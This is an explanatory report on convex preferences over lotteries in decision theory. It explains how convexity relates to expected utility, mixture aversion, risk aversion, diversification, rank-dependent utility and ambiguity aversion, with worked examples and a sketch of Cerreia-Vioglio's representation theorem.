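# Convex preferences over lotteries: what the axiom says and when it amounts to expected utility

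## What does it mean for a preference over lotteries to be convex?

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and a preference over lotteries is convex when a probability mixture of two lotteries is never worse than the worse of the two. If an agent with convex preferences is indifferent between lotteries p and q, a coin flip between them can be as good as p and q or better, but not worse. Expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, is more restrictive because it requires the coin flip to be exactly as good as p and q.

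Every expected utility maximiser therefore has a convex preference, but many agents with convex preferences do not maximise expected utility. Economists often rely on convexity. It helps guarantee that markets and games have equilibria, as Quah and Tang (2026) point out in *Revealed Convex Preference*. Researchers who study risk have paid it less attention for its own sake. Cerreia-Vioglio (2009) noted in *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space* that earlier theorists of risk had mostly derived convexity from a stronger axiom or combined it with other assumptions.

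### Lotteries, mixtures and the triangle

Given a finite list of outcomes, a lottery p assigns a probability p(x) to each outcome x, and the probabilities add up to one. Getting x for certain is also a lottery, which can be written as x.

The mixture αp + (1−α)q gives each outcome x the probability αp(x) + (1−α)q(x). Say p is an even chance of $100 or nothing, and q is $40 for sure. Then ½p + ½q is a 25% chance of $100, a 25% chance of nothing and a 50% chance of $40. Flipping a coin to choose between p and q, then playing the chosen lottery, gives the same final probabilities, so the theory treats it as the same lottery. Economists call this the reduction of compound lotteries. The definitions below all depend on this assumption, though it could fail for someone who enjoys the coin flip or hates waiting for it.

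Lotteries over three outcomes can be drawn as points in a right-angled triangle, because the probabilities add up to one and any two of them fix the third. Let x₁ be the worst outcome, x₂ the middle one and x₃ the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), like most of the literature, puts the probability of x₁ on the horizontal axis and the probability of x₃ on the vertical axis. The bottom-left corner is then x₂ for sure, the top-left corner x₃ for sure, and the bottom-right corner x₁ for sure. Moving up or to the left shifts probability towards a better outcome, so an agent who wants better outcomes to be more likely has indifference curves that slope upwards and prefers those further up and to the left. The mixtures of two lotteries are the points on the straight segment between them.

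### Expected utility

A preference here is always complete (the agent can rank any two lotteries, possibly as tied) and transitive (if p is at least as good as q and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r). Most results also need continuity. In Cerreia-Vioglio's version, for any lotteries p, q and r, the set of weights α at which αp + (1−α)q is at least as good as r contains its boundary points, and so does the set at which the mixture is at most as good as r. Roughly, as the weight rises from 0 to 1, the mixture cannot go from better than r to worse than r without being tied with r at some weight.

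Expected utility needs one more axiom, independence. For any lotteries p, q and r and any weight α above zero, p must be at least as good as q exactly when αp + (1−α)r is at least as good as αq + (1−α)r. Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion therefore never changes their ranking.

The usual defence of independence, as Machina (1990) presents it in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, uses a coin that lands tails with probability 1−α. Before the flip, you must choose whether you would get p or q if it lands heads. If it lands tails, you get r whichever you chose. If it lands heads, you face a plain choice between p and q, so it seems only rational to choose as you would have without the coin. Machina treats this as an argument about how people should choose, and reports a good deal of evidence that they often choose otherwise.

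The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem ties these axioms to a formula. A preference over lotteries is complete, transitive and continuous and satisfies independence if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by

E_u p = the sum, over all outcomes x, of p(x)u(x).

This sum is the expected utility of p under u. The function u is unique except for its zero point and unit, since adding a constant to it or multiplying it by a positive number does not change the ranking of lotteries. Machina describes the formula as linear in the probabilities. In the triangle, the indifference curves are parallel straight lines with slope (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) / (u(x₃) − u(x₂)), so the slope of one curve determines the agent's preferences over the whole triangle.

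Under independence, a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either one. Suppose p and q tie. By independence, mixing each with q, at weight 1−α on q, preserves the tie, so αp + (1−α)q ties with αq + (1−α)q, which is q. This property is weaker than independence, and theorists have studied it separately as betweenness.

### The definition of convexity and its equivalent forms

Convexity keeps half of that neutrality. A preference is convex when, for any p at least as good as q and any α between 0 and 1, the mixture αp + (1−α)q is at least as good as q. Quah and Tang list three other conditions, each equivalent to this one:

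- For every lottery r, the upper contour set of r (all lotteries at least as good as r) is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points.
- For every lottery r, the set of lotteries strictly better than r is convex.
- For every finite menu of lotteries, everything in the menu's convex hull, which is the set of all mixtures of its members, is at least as good as the menu's worst member.

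The pairwise definition implies that upper contour sets are convex. If p and q are both in the upper contour set of r, and p is at least as good as q, then any mixture of them is at least as good as q, and therefore as r, so it is in the set too. Conversely, if upper contour sets are convex, then the upper contour set of q contains p and q and so every mixture of them, which is the pairwise definition. For menus, every member lies in the upper contour set of the worst member, and since that set is convex, it contains the menu's convex hull. A menu of two gives back the pairwise definition. The pairwise definition also follows if the strictly better sets are all convex. If some mixture m of p and q were worse than both, then p and q would be in the set of lotteries strictly better than m. Since that set is convex, it would also contain m, but m can't be strictly better than itself.

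Another common wording mentions only ties: if p and q are indifferent, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. Cerreia-Vioglio uses this axiom under the name "Mixing". If preferences are continuous, the two wordings are equivalent. Suppose p is better than q but some mixture m of the two is worse than q. By continuity, some lottery p′ between p and m is indifferent to q. Since m is a mixture of p′ and q, the axiom implies that m is at least as good as q, which is a contradiction. The argument needs continuity because a ranking with no ties satisfies the tie version trivially, even if it ranks some mixtures below both of the lotteries being mixed.

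The contour-set form is probably the easiest to use, because it shows how to build convex preferences. Quah and Tang start with a convex region and a smaller convex region inside it. Their preference ranks everything in the inner region first, the rest of the outer region second and all remaining lotteries last. Every upper contour set is then one of the two regions or the whole space, so the preference is convex. It is also discontinuous and has large areas of indifference, both of which convexity allows.

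Richter and Rubinstein (2019), in *Convex preferences*, recast convexity as a form of argument. Suppose that, for every assignment of utilities to outcomes, some lottery the agent likes at least as much as p has an expected utility no higher than q's. Then q must be at least as good as p. For continuous preferences, this condition is equivalent to convexity. Convexity implies the condition because it makes the set of lotteries at least as good as p convex, and continuity makes that set closed. If q lay outside the set, a straight line (or a plane, with more outcomes) would separate the two. Under the utilities that correspond to that line, every lottery in the set would have a strictly higher expected utility than q, so the required lottery could not exist.

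### A running example

One small example will serve throughout. There are four outcomes: w is the worst, c is the best, and a and b lie in between. Two utility functions, u and v, agree about w and c and disagree about a and b. The agent works out the expected utility of a lottery under each function and keeps the lower figure:

V(p) = min(E_u p, E_v p).

| | w | a | b | c | ½a + ½b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
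| Expected utility under u | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility under v | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| V, the lower of the two | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Cerreia-Vioglio interprets such a rule as describing an agent who is unsure what the outcomes are worth and gives most weight to the least favourable evaluation. Here a might be nearly as good as c or only a little better than w, and b is good exactly when a is bad. A cautious agent therefore scores a for sure at 0.2, and b the same. The even mixture of a and b scores 0.5, because its expected utility is 0.5 whichever utility function is right. A lottery that gives c with probability α and w otherwise scores exactly α, so the agent is indifferent between a and a 20% chance of c, and between the even mixture and a 50% chance of c.

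The preference is convex. If p and q both score at least t, then both have expected utility of at least t under u and under v. The expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its components, so it is also at least t under both u and v, and the mixture scores at least t. This argument does not depend on the particular numbers, and Richter and Rubinstein prove more generally that any ranking by the worst score across a set of criteria is convex relative to those criteria.

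These preferences violate independence. Since a and b tie, independence requires that mixing each of them half and half with b preserve the tie, but ½a + ½b scores 0.5 and b scores 0.2. Strict preferences can also reverse. Suppose q is a 30% chance of c and a 70% chance of w, so that q scores 0.3 and beats a. When both are mixed equally with b, ½a + ½b still scores 0.5, while ½q + ½b has expected utility 0.25 under u and 0.55 under v and so scores 0.25. The mixture with a is now preferred. In terms of Machina's coin, what the agent wants on heads depends on what comes up on tails. Getting b on tails makes a attractive on heads, because a has high expected utility under u, where b's is low.

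### Strict convexity and mixture aversion

A preference is strictly convex when, for any two different lotteries p and q with p at least as good as q, every mixture that gives both positive weight is strictly better than q. Expected utility over three or more outcomes never satisfies this, because some distinct lotteries have the same expected utility, and every mixture of them has that expected utility too.

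The running example isn't strictly convex either, even though its agent sometimes strictly prefers a mixture. Both b and the lottery that gives a 20% chance of a, a 20% chance of b and a 60% chance of w score 0.2, with u giving the lower value each time. Their even mixture (10% a, 60% b, 30% w) has expected utility 0.2 under u and 0.5 under v, so it also scores 0.2. Mixing helps this agent only when u gives the lower value for one lottery and v gives the lower value for the other. When the same function gives the lower value for both, the agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser.

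Mixture aversion is the mirror image of convexity. It requires that a mixture is never better than its better component, or equivalently, that the set of lotteries at most as good as any given one is convex. Replacing the minimum in the example with a maximum gives a mixture-averse preference, with 0.8 for a, 0.8 for b and only 0.5 for the coin flip. Sarver (2018), in *Dynamic Mixture-Averse Preferences*, introduced mixture aversion as the main axiom of a model of choice over time. Dillenberger and Segal (2025), in *Allocation Mechanisms with Mixture-Averse Preferences*, studied how to allocate goods among mixture-averse agents. Expected utility preferences are both convex and mixture-averse, because they are neutral towards mixing. A preference can also be neither, if the agent likes some mixtures and dislikes others.

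"Convex" in "convex preference" describes the upper contour sets, but when Dillenberger and Segal call the preferences they study strictly quasi-convex, they are describing the numerical function that represents those preferences. A quasi-convex preference is therefore the opposite of a convex one. Cerreia-Vioglio calls this opposite property "Concavity".

### Why the property belongs to the ranking

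A numerical representation of a preference is a function that gives one lottery a higher number than another exactly when the agent prefers it. If V is a representation, so is f(V) for any strictly increasing function f, because f preserves the order of the numbers. A property of V is therefore a property of the preference only if f(V) also has it for every such f.

Applying f does, however, preserve quasi-concavity. A function is quasi-concave when, for every number t, the set of lotteries with a value of at least t is convex. For a function that represents a preference, these sets are the preference's upper contour sets, and applying f changes only the number t attached to each one. So a preference is convex if and only if its representations are quasi-concave. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (De Giorgi and Mahmoud, 2015) states this result for portfolios of assets,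 and it carries over to lotteries because it depends only on the shape of these sets.

Concavity of the representing function is a stronger property than convexity of the preference, and rescaling the function can destroy it. A function is concave when its value at a mixture is at least the weighted average of its values at the components. The function V of the running example is concave because it is the minimum of two linear functions. Its cube, V³, ranks all lotteries exactly as V does, so it represents the same convex preference. But V³ is not concave, since its value at an even chance of w and c is 0.125, while the average of its values at w and c is 0.5. De Giorgi and Mahmoud add that some convex preferences have no concave representation on any scale.

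A preference is an expected utility preference exactly when at least one of its representations is linear in the probabilities. The cube of expected utility also represents such a preference, because the value that the agent attaches to whole lotteries is ordinal. The utilities of the outcomes, however, are what Machina calls cardinal, meaning that only their zero and unit can be chosen freely.

### Why the difference needs three outcomes

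With only two outcomes, one better than the other, a lottery can be described by a single number, the probability π of the better outcome. If the agent always prefers a higher π, it ranks lotteries by expected utility, with utility 1 for the better outcome and 0 for the worse. A mixture of two lotteries has a π somewhere between theirs, so it is never worse than the worse lottery (convexity) and never better than the better one (mixture aversion). Convexity, mixture aversion and expected utility therefore all hold, and choices between such lotteries cannot distinguish them.

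Without the condition that the agent always wants more chance of the better outcome, a convex preference over two outcomes can violate expected utility. For example, when the running example is restricted to a and b, which tie, the score rises from 0.2 at α = 0 to 0.5 at α = ½ and falls back to 0.2 at α = 1, where α is the probability of a. Richter and Rubinstein show that the strictly convex preferences on a line are exactly the single-peaked ones, and here the peak happens to be in the middle.

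With three outcomes, convex preferences can violate expected utility even when no two outcomes are tied. Take $0, $50 and $100, with utilities 0, 0.8 and 1 on one scale and 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2 on another, and again let the agent score each lottery by the lower of its two expected utilities. Both scales rise with money, so the agent always wants better outcomes to be more likely. The sure $50 scores 0.5, and so does an even chance of $0 and $100. Their even mixture has expected utility 0.65 on one scale and 0.6 on the other, so it scores 0.6 and the agent prefers it to both, whereas expected utility would require indifference among all three.

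In the triangle, the indifference curve that joins these two lotteries starts at the southwestern corner with a slope of 3/7. It bends to a slope of 4 where the probability of $50 drops to 0.4, then runs up to the midpoint of the long side. The region northwest of the curve is convex, as the definition requires, and the straight segment between the two lotteries lies inside that region.

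## Is liking mixtures the same as being risk averse or liking diversification?

Liking mixtures, being risk averse and liking diversification are separate properties. They are easy to confuse because risk aversion is equivalent to liking diversification under expected utility, and because economists use the word "convex" for both mixtures and portfolios. A mixture combines the probabilities of two lotteries, whereas splitting money between two assets combines their payoffs.

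### Averaging payoffs and mixing probabilities

Suppose asset X pays 4 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, while asset Y pays the reverse. The agent maximises expected utility with u(x) = √x, so each asset alone has expected utility ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1.

If the agent puts half the money into each asset, the portfolio pays 2 on either heads or tails, so its utility is √2, or about 1.41. The agent gains by averaging payoffs.

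Suppose the agent instead flips a second coin to decide whether to hold X or Y. The final probabilities are still an even chance of 4 or nothing, as they were for X alone and for Y alone, so expected utility is still 1. X and Y give the same lottery, as does every mixture of them, so an agent who cares only about final probabilities neither gains nor loses from mixing them.

The portfolio's payoff also depends on how the assets' payoffs are related, which their two lotteries do not determine. If Y paid 4 on heads, as X does, the portfolio would be X again, with expected utility 1. If Y's payoff depended on a separate coin, the portfolio would pay 4 with probability ¼, 2 with probability ½ and nothing with probability ¼, with expected utility of about 1.21. The mixture of X and Y is the same lottery in all of these cases. Theorists of diversification therefore describe an asset as a function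 that assigns a payoff to each state of the world, here heads or tails.

Averaging payoffs and mixing lotteries affect variance differently. Wang and Wu (2024), in *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions*, point out that variance is convex in payoffs but concave in mixtures. The variance of the averaged payoff is therefore at most the average of the two variances, while the variance of the mixture is at least that average. For example, 1 for sure and 3 for sure both have zero variance. Averaging them gives 2 for sure, which also has zero variance, but mixing them evenly gives a variance of 1.

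Here, a preference is convex over payoffs if, whenever X is at least as good as Y, every portfolio of the two is at least as good as Y. This property is also the usual formal definition of a taste for diversification. Its name varies across the literature. De Giorgi and Mahmoud call it "convex preferences", and He, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Diversification Preferences and Risk Attitudes*, report that other authors call it concavity, quasi-convexity or quasi-concavity. In this report, "convex preference" without qualification still refers to mixtures of lotteries.

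### Diversification under expected utility

Risk aversion has a weak and a strong form. An agent is weakly risk averse if getting the expected value of a lottery for sure is always at least as good as the lottery. An agent is strongly risk averse if they never prefer a mean-preserving spread of a lottery, which moves probability outwards while keeping the expected value the same, to the lottery itself. Under expected utility, weak risk aversion, strong risk aversion and convexity over payoffs are each equivalent to a concave utility of money.

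Concavity of u is enough for an expected utility maximizer to like diversification. Let a portfolio put weight α on asset X and 1−α on asset Y. Since u is concave, u(αX + (1−α)Y) ≥ αu(X) + (1−α)u(Y) in every state. Taking expectations over states shows that the portfolio's expected utility is at least the weighted average of the two assets' expected utilities, and so at least the lower of them.

For the converse, suppose that u is continuous but not concave. Then there are amounts x and y whose midpoint has less utility than the average of u(x) and u(y). Let one asset pay x if a fair coin lands heads and y if it lands tails, and let another pay the reverse. The agent is indifferent between the two assets, but the even portfolio pays the midpoint for sure, which is worse. Principi, Wakker and Wang (2024), in *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms*, prove the equivalence without a fair coin.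 They need only some event with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and it suffices to check assets that move in opposite directions, as these two do. They like this characterisation because an observer can use it without knowing the agent's probabilities, whereas the usual tests of risk aversion require the observer to calculate expected values.

Expected utility is linear in probabilities whatever the shape of u, so the agent's attitudes to risk and diversification don't affect its attitude to mixtures. An agent with u(x) = x² gets expected utility 8 from X and utility 4 from a sure 2, so it refuses to diversify. This agent is risk loving, but its preference over lotteries is still convex.

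### Dekel's result

Once independence fails, risk aversion no longer guarantees a taste for diversification. Dekel (1989), in *Asset Demands Without the Independence Axiom*, showed that convexity over lotteries and strong risk aversion together imply a taste for diversification, provided preferences are continuous and respect stochastic dominance (moving probability to higher payoffs is an improvement).

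The proof has two steps, one for each assumption. Take several assets that tie, and compare the portfolio with the corresponding mixture, which selects asset i with a probability equal to its portfolio weight. The portfolio and the mixture have the same expected value. By the argument in the previous subsection, every concave u gives the portfolio at least as much expected utility as the mixture. The mixture is therefore a mean-preserving spread of the portfolio, and a risk-averse agent finds the portfolio at least as good. Since the preference is convex over lotteries, the mixture is in turn at least as good as the worst of the assets, and they all tie. So

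V(portfolio) ≥ V(mixture) ≥ V(each asset).

The agent with u(x) = x² is not risk averse. It values the mixture of X and Y exactly as much as each asset, but it values the portfolio less.

A risk-averse agent can have preferences that are not convex. Dekel used the function V = g(E v) + g(E x), where E x is the expected payoff, E v is the expected value of a concave function v, and g is increasing. A mean-preserving spread leaves E x unchanged and cannot raise E v, so the agent is risk averse. For example, let g(z) = z², and let v(x) equal x up to 1 and 1 above that. The agent chooses between 1 for sure and an asset that pays 7 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise.

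| | E v | E x | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for sure | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 with probability 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Even portfolio of the two | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Even mixture of the two | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The agent is indifferent between the two assets but likes the even portfolio, which pays 4 with probability 0.2 and 0.5 otherwise, less than either. For this agent, averaging the payoffs is no better than mixing the lotteries, and the agent dislikes the mixture. Dekel connects such behaviour to the "plungers" in James Tobin's work on portfolios in the 1950s, who are risk averse but put everything into a single asset. Tobin had noticed that his derivation of preferences over mean and variance from expected utility could not produce plungers.

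Dekel also proved that a taste for diversification implies strong risk aversion. For example, suppose a lottery pays 0, 3 or 6 with equal probability. With three equally likely states, assets that pay (0, 3, 6), (3, 6, 0) and (6, 0, 3) across the states all give this lottery, so the agent is indifferent among them. An equal split among the three pays 3 in every state, so an agent who likes diversification must find 3 for sure at least as good as the lottery. Rotating payoffs works for any finite lottery with rational probabilities, and continuity extends the result to the rest. To get strong risk aversion, Dekel applied the same rotation to one part of a larger lottery and left the remainder fixed.

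The rotation works because the assets have the same lottery, so mixing their lotteries changes nothing and the agent's attitude to mixtures doesn't matter. He and colleagues use this to ask how much liking for diversification one has to assume to get risk aversion. Liking to diversify between exchangeable assets, whose joint distribution stays the same if they swap places, is equivalent to strong risk aversion. Assuming this liking only for assets that have the same lottery and move in exactly opposite directions gives a condition that is weaker than strong risk aversion and stronger than weak risk aversion.

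Their proof that it implies weak risk aversion pairs an asset with a mirror image that pays most where the asset pays least. The portfolio of the two has the same mean as the asset and a narrower range, and the agent likes it at least as much as the asset. Repeating the step with the portfolio in place of the asset narrows the range again, until only the mean is left. Diversifying between assets that rise and fall together has no such effect, and He and colleagues describe strongly risk-seeking agents who never object to diversifying in this way.

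### Rank-dependent utility

Convexity over lotteries is sufficient for Dekel's result but not necessary. The best-known agents who diversify without it follow rank-dependent utility, a theory that John Quiggin introduced in 1982. These agents distort the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. Order the outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, write uᵢ for the utility of xᵢ, and let Gᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. Then

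V(p) = u₁ + w(G₂)(u₂ − u₁) + w(G₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + w(Gₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

where w is an increasing function with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. The agent is sure of at least u₁, and each further step up in utility counts in proportion to the distorted probability of reaching it. If w(G) = G, the formula reduces to expected utility. If w is convex, then w(G) is at most G, and the agent gives the better outcomes less weight than their probabilities warrant. The usual name for this is pessimism.

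A convex w makes V convex in the probabilities. Under the mixture αp + (1−α)q, the probability of getting xᵢ or better is α times its value under p plus 1−α times its value under q. Since w is convex, the distorted value of this average is at most the average of the distorted values. The utility steps uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁ are not negative, so multiplying by them and adding up preserves the inequality:

V(αp + (1−α)q) ≤ αV(p) + (1−α)V(q).

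The right-hand side is at most the larger of V(p) and V(q), so the agent is mixture averse.

For a numerical case, take w(G) = G² and u(x) = x. Getting 4 for sure is worth 4. A 2/3 chance of 9, and nothing otherwise, is worth (2/3)² × 9 = 4, so the two tie. Their even mixture gives 9 with probability 1/3, 4 with probability 1/2 and nothing with probability 1/6. The chance of at least 4 is 5/6 and the chance of 9 is 1/3, so the mixture is worth

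(5/6)² × 4 + (1/3)² × 5 = 2.78 + 0.56 = 3.33.

The loss comes from the extra weight a pessimist gives to small chances of the worst outcome. In the risky lottery, the 1/3 chance of nothing has a weight of 1 − (2/3)² = 0.56. The mixture halves that chance to 1/6, but its weight falls only to 0.31, which is more than half of 0.56. The chance of 9 also halves, but its weight falls by three quarters, from 0.44 to 0.11.

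The same agent values a portfolio of the two assets as much as either asset alone. Half of the sure 4 plus half of the risky asset pays 6.5 with probability 2/3 and 2 otherwise, which is worth 2 + (2/3)² × 4.5 = 4. The second inequality in Dekel's chain fails here, because the mixture is worth less than each asset. The first inequality holds, and the portfolio is worth 0.67 more than the mixture, which exactly offsets that shortfall. When assets hedge each other, the agent strictly gains from diversifying. X and Y from the first example are worth 1 each, and the even portfolio is worth 2.

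This pattern is general. De Giorgi and Mahmoud report that rank-dependent agents, whose w is continuous and strictly increasing, are strongly risk averse exactly when u is concave and w is convex, and that they like diversification under the same conditions. Wakker (1994) proved in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion* that such an agent is mixture averse if and only if w is convex, and has a convex preference if and only if w is concave. He calls mixture aversion "probabilistic risk aversion" to distinguish it from the risk aversion that comes from the utility of money. Proving that mixture aversion implies a convex w is much harder than the derivation above, and Wakker says specialists were surprised to learn that nobody had done it before.

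Together, these results imply that, within rank-dependent utility, a strongly risk-averse agent has a convex preference over lotteries only if w is both convex and concave, and therefore linear, in which case the agent maximises expected utility. All other strongly risk-averse agents in this model like portfolios and are averse to mixtures. Agents with a concave w and linear u like mixtures and are averse to portfolios. For example, an agent with w(G) = √G and u(x) = x values X at 2.83 and 2 for sure at only 2, so the agent is risk seeking. The same agent values both 4 for sure and a 16/81 chance of 9 at 4, but values their even mixture at 4.67.

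Wakker's equivalence requires w to be strictly increasing. Wang and Wu showed that without this requirement, the only additional mixture-averse cases are weighted averages of the worst payoff and a quantile, such as the median. If an agent ranks lotteries by their median, w jumps from 0 to 1 at one half. This w is not convex, but mixing two lotteries never raises the median above the higher of their medians.

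Outside rank-dependent utility, some agents like both mixtures and diversification. For example, an agent may value a lottery at its lowest expected utility across several concave utility functions. But requiring both can still be restrictive. Wang and Wu consider continuous valuations in which adding a given sure amount to every payoff changes the value equally for every lottery. If such a valuation is concave both in payoffs and in probabilities, it is a multiple of the expected payoff.

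### Quadratic utility

Quadratic utility lets the agent's attitude to mixtures go either way. The agent evaluates a lottery by the formula

V(p) = the sum, over all pairs of outcomes x and y, of p(x)p(y)φ(x, y),

where φ is a function that does not depend on the order of x and y. One can read V as the expected value of φ when two independent draws come from the same lottery. Expected utility is the special case in which φ(x, y) is the average of u(x) and u(y). This theory is unrelated to the quadratic utility of money, u(x) = x − bx², which is common in older work on portfolios. An agent with that u maximises expected utility and is neutral towards mixtures.

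In the running example, a scores 0.8 on u and 0.2 on v, and b scores the reverse. These utility functions can produce either a convex or a mixture-averse preference, depending on how V combines the two expected utilities. If V is their product, a and b are each worth 0.16 and their even mixture is worth 0.25. This preference is convex because the pairs of positive numbers whose product is at least t form a convex region. If V is the sum of their squares, a and b are each worth 0.68 and the mixture is worth 0.5. This preference is mixture averse because the pairs of numbers whose squares add up to at most t form a disc, which is convex. V was also a sum of squares for Dekel's plunger.

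A familiar rule from finance is also mixture averse. Suppose an investor values a lottery at V, its mean minus a quarter of its variance. The variance equals the mean of x² minus the square of the mean of x, so V is a linear function of the probabilities plus a quarter of the squared mean, which makes it convex in the probabilities. Asset X, which pays 4 or 0 with equal probability, is worth 2 − 1 = 1, the same as 1 for sure. An even mixture of X and the sure 1 is worth about 0.94, but a portfolio split evenly between them, which pays 2.5 or 0.5, is worth 1.25. The investor likes diversification because variance is convex in payoffs, but dislikes mixing because variance is concave in probabilities.

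### When the probabilities are unknown

In the theory of ambiguity, which studies choices where the agent isn't told the probabilities, pessimists like mixtures. David Schmeidler set out this idea in 1989, and Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler developed another version the same year. In their framework, which Principi and colleagues describe, the agent chooses among acts. An act assigns a lottery with known probabilities to each state, but the probabilities of the states are unknown. Mixing two acts means mixing their lotteries within each state.

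Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. One bet pays a prize with utility 1 if the ball drawn is red, and another pays the same prize if it is black. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent considers a set of possible probabilities and values each bet at its lowest expected utility over that set. If the chance of red could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, each bet is worth 0.2. In the even mixture, a fair coin decides which bet the agent holds, so the agent wins with probability ½ whichever colour is drawn. The mixture's expected utility is 0.5 under every probability in the set, so the agent strictly prefers it to both bets. The bets and their mixture have the same scores as a, b and their mixture in the running example, where the agent is unsure about the utilities rather than the probabilities.

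Schmeidler's model replaces the probability of each event with a number W that need not add up across events. The agent applies the rank-dependent formula, with W of the event "xᵢ or better" in place of w(Gᵢ). If W is 0.2 for red, 0.2 for black and 1 for the two together, the bets and the mixture again score 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. Schmeidler proved that the preference over acts is convex exactly when W is convex, which means that for any events A and B,

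W(A or B) + W(A and B) ≥ W(A) + W(B).

Convexity became the standard definition of ambiguity aversion. It accounts for Daniel Ellsberg's observation that people would rather bet on a known even chance than on an urn whose mix of colors is unknown.

Wakker noted the apparent paradox that pessimism means disliking mixtures when the probabilities are known and liking them when they are not. His explanation is that models of ambiguity assume expected utility for lotteries with known probabilities. Pessimistic agents in these models are neutral towards known risk but dislike unknown risk, so they like mixing within states, which replaces some of the unknown risk with known risk.

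Because the agent applies expected utility within each state, the utility of a coin flip between two prizes is the average of their utilities. Mixing acts therefore averages utilities state by state, much as a portfolio of X and Y averages payoffs state by state. When the states have known probabilities, rank-dependent utility fits Schmeidler's formula with W(A) = w(P(A)), and W is convex if w is. The same convex w therefore leads the agent to like averages within states and to dislike mixtures of final probabilities.

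If the agent does not apply expected utility to known probabilities, a liking for hedges need not coincide with a liking for mixtures under ambiguity either. In *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, Dean and Ortoleva use a single axiom to capture pessimism about both acts and lotteries. They define the average of two prizes as the prize whose utility lies halfway between theirs, extend this to lotteries and acts, and require that an average of two equally good acts is never worse than either. Together with some standard conditions, the axiom implies that the agent evaluates acts by the worst of several probability assignments, and lotteries by the worst of several convex distortions w.

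Such an agent may dislike Schmeidler's kind of mixture. Suppose the chance of red lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent uses the single distortion w(G) = G². The agent values a bet on either colour at 0.4. The even mixture gives a known ½ chance of the prize in both states, which the agent values at only 0.25. The agent would also rather bet on the urn than on a fair coin, the reverse of Ellsberg's pattern. To rule this out, Dean and Ortoleva add an axiom that keeps the agent's distortion of known probabilities milder than the distortion of unknown ones.

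## What does convexity alone guarantee?

The convex preferences described so far come from different rules. One agent takes the lower of two expected utilities, another multiplies two expected utilities, and a rank-dependent agent with a concave w distorts probabilities. Cerreia-Vioglio proved that one formula represents all of these preferences, and every other convex preference, as long as they are continuous.

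Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and let h be any utility function on them. Cerreia-Vioglio's theorem is that a preference is complete, transitive, convex and mixture continuous (the continuity condition introduced with expected utility) if and only if it has a representation

V(p) = inf over h of U(E_h p, h),

where U(t, h) is weakly increasing in the number t. For a fixed h, the quantity U(E_h p, h) is the expected utility of p under h, passed through an increasing function that can differ from one h to another. Call it a distorted expected utility. The infimum is the greatest lower bound of these numbers, which is the lowest of them whenever there is a lowest one. The utility functions h include absurd ones that rank the worst outcome first. They all give the value 1 to some arbitrarily chosen outcome, but this only removes the freedom to add a constant. U can also equal +∞, in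 which case that h has no influence on V. There are some regularity conditions on U too, chiefly that V must come out finite and continuous along every segment of mixtures.

The formula produces a convex preference for the same reason the running example does. Under any h, the expected utility of a mixture of p and q is at least the lower of their two expected utilities. U is increasing in its first argument, so this still holds after the distortion. The value of the mixture is therefore at least the lower of V(p) and V(q).

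### The proof from convexity to the formula

The other direction starts from a convex preference and has to find U. With finitely many outcomes, Cerreia-Vioglio shows, the axioms make every upper contour set closed, and a 1987 theorem by Monteiro supplies a representation V that is continuous along segments. Now define

U*(t, h) = sup{V(q) : E_h q ≤ t}.

U* is the highest value available from lotteries whose expected utility under h is at most t (or −∞ if there are no such lotteries). It is analogous to indirect utility in consumer theory, which is the highest utility a shopper can reach with a given income at given prices. Here h corresponds to the prices and t to the income. Raising t never makes a lottery unavailable, so U* is weakly increasing in t.

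It remains to show that V(p) equals the infimum over h of U*(E_h p, h).

**The infimum is at least V(p).** At any prices h, the lottery p costs E_h p. An income of E_h p is therefore enough to buy p, so U*(E_h p, h) is at least V(p).

**The infimum is at most V(p).** If p is a best lottery, no lottery has a higher value, so U*(E_h p, h) = V(p) for every h. Otherwise, pick a small ε > 0 and let B be the set of lotteries with a value of at least V(p) + ε. Because V is continuous along the segment from p to a better lottery, B is not empty if ε is small enough. B is also closed and convex, and p lies outside it. By the separating hyperplane theorem, some hyperplane (in the triangle, a straight line) has p strictly on one side and all of B on the other. A hyperplane in the space of lotteries consists of lotteries with the same expected utility under some h, so there is an h with

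E_h p < E_h q for every q in B.

At these prices, an income of E_h p buys nothing in B, so every lottery it can buy has value below V(p) + ε. Hence U*(E_h p, h) is at most V(p) + ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the infimum over h is at most V(p). The separating h may change as ε shrinks, which is why the theorem has an infimum rather than a minimum.

### Where the proof uses convexity

The first half of the argument works for any V, and the second half uses convexity to make B convex so that a hyperplane can separate B from p.

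Without convexity, the formula can overvalue a lottery. In the mixture-averse version of the running example, a lottery's score is the higher of its two expected utilities, so a and b score 0.8 each and ½a + ½b scores only 0.5. For any h, the mixture's expected utility under h is the average of h(a) and h(b), so at least one of a and b has an expected utility under h no higher than the mixture's. Any upper limit on expected utility under h that admits the mixture therefore also admits a lottery that scores 0.8. This makes U* at least 0.8 at the mixture, above its score of 0.5. The lotteries that score at least 0.8 include a and b but not their midpoint, and no straight cut can exclude the midpoint while keeping both a and b.

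In general, we cannot use hyperplanes to distinguish a set from its convex hull. The support function of a set gives the highest value that each linear function reaches on it. A set and its closed convex hull have the same support function, a fact that *Dual representations for quasiconvex compositions with applications to systemic risk measures* (2021) derives from the basic duality theorem for convex functions.

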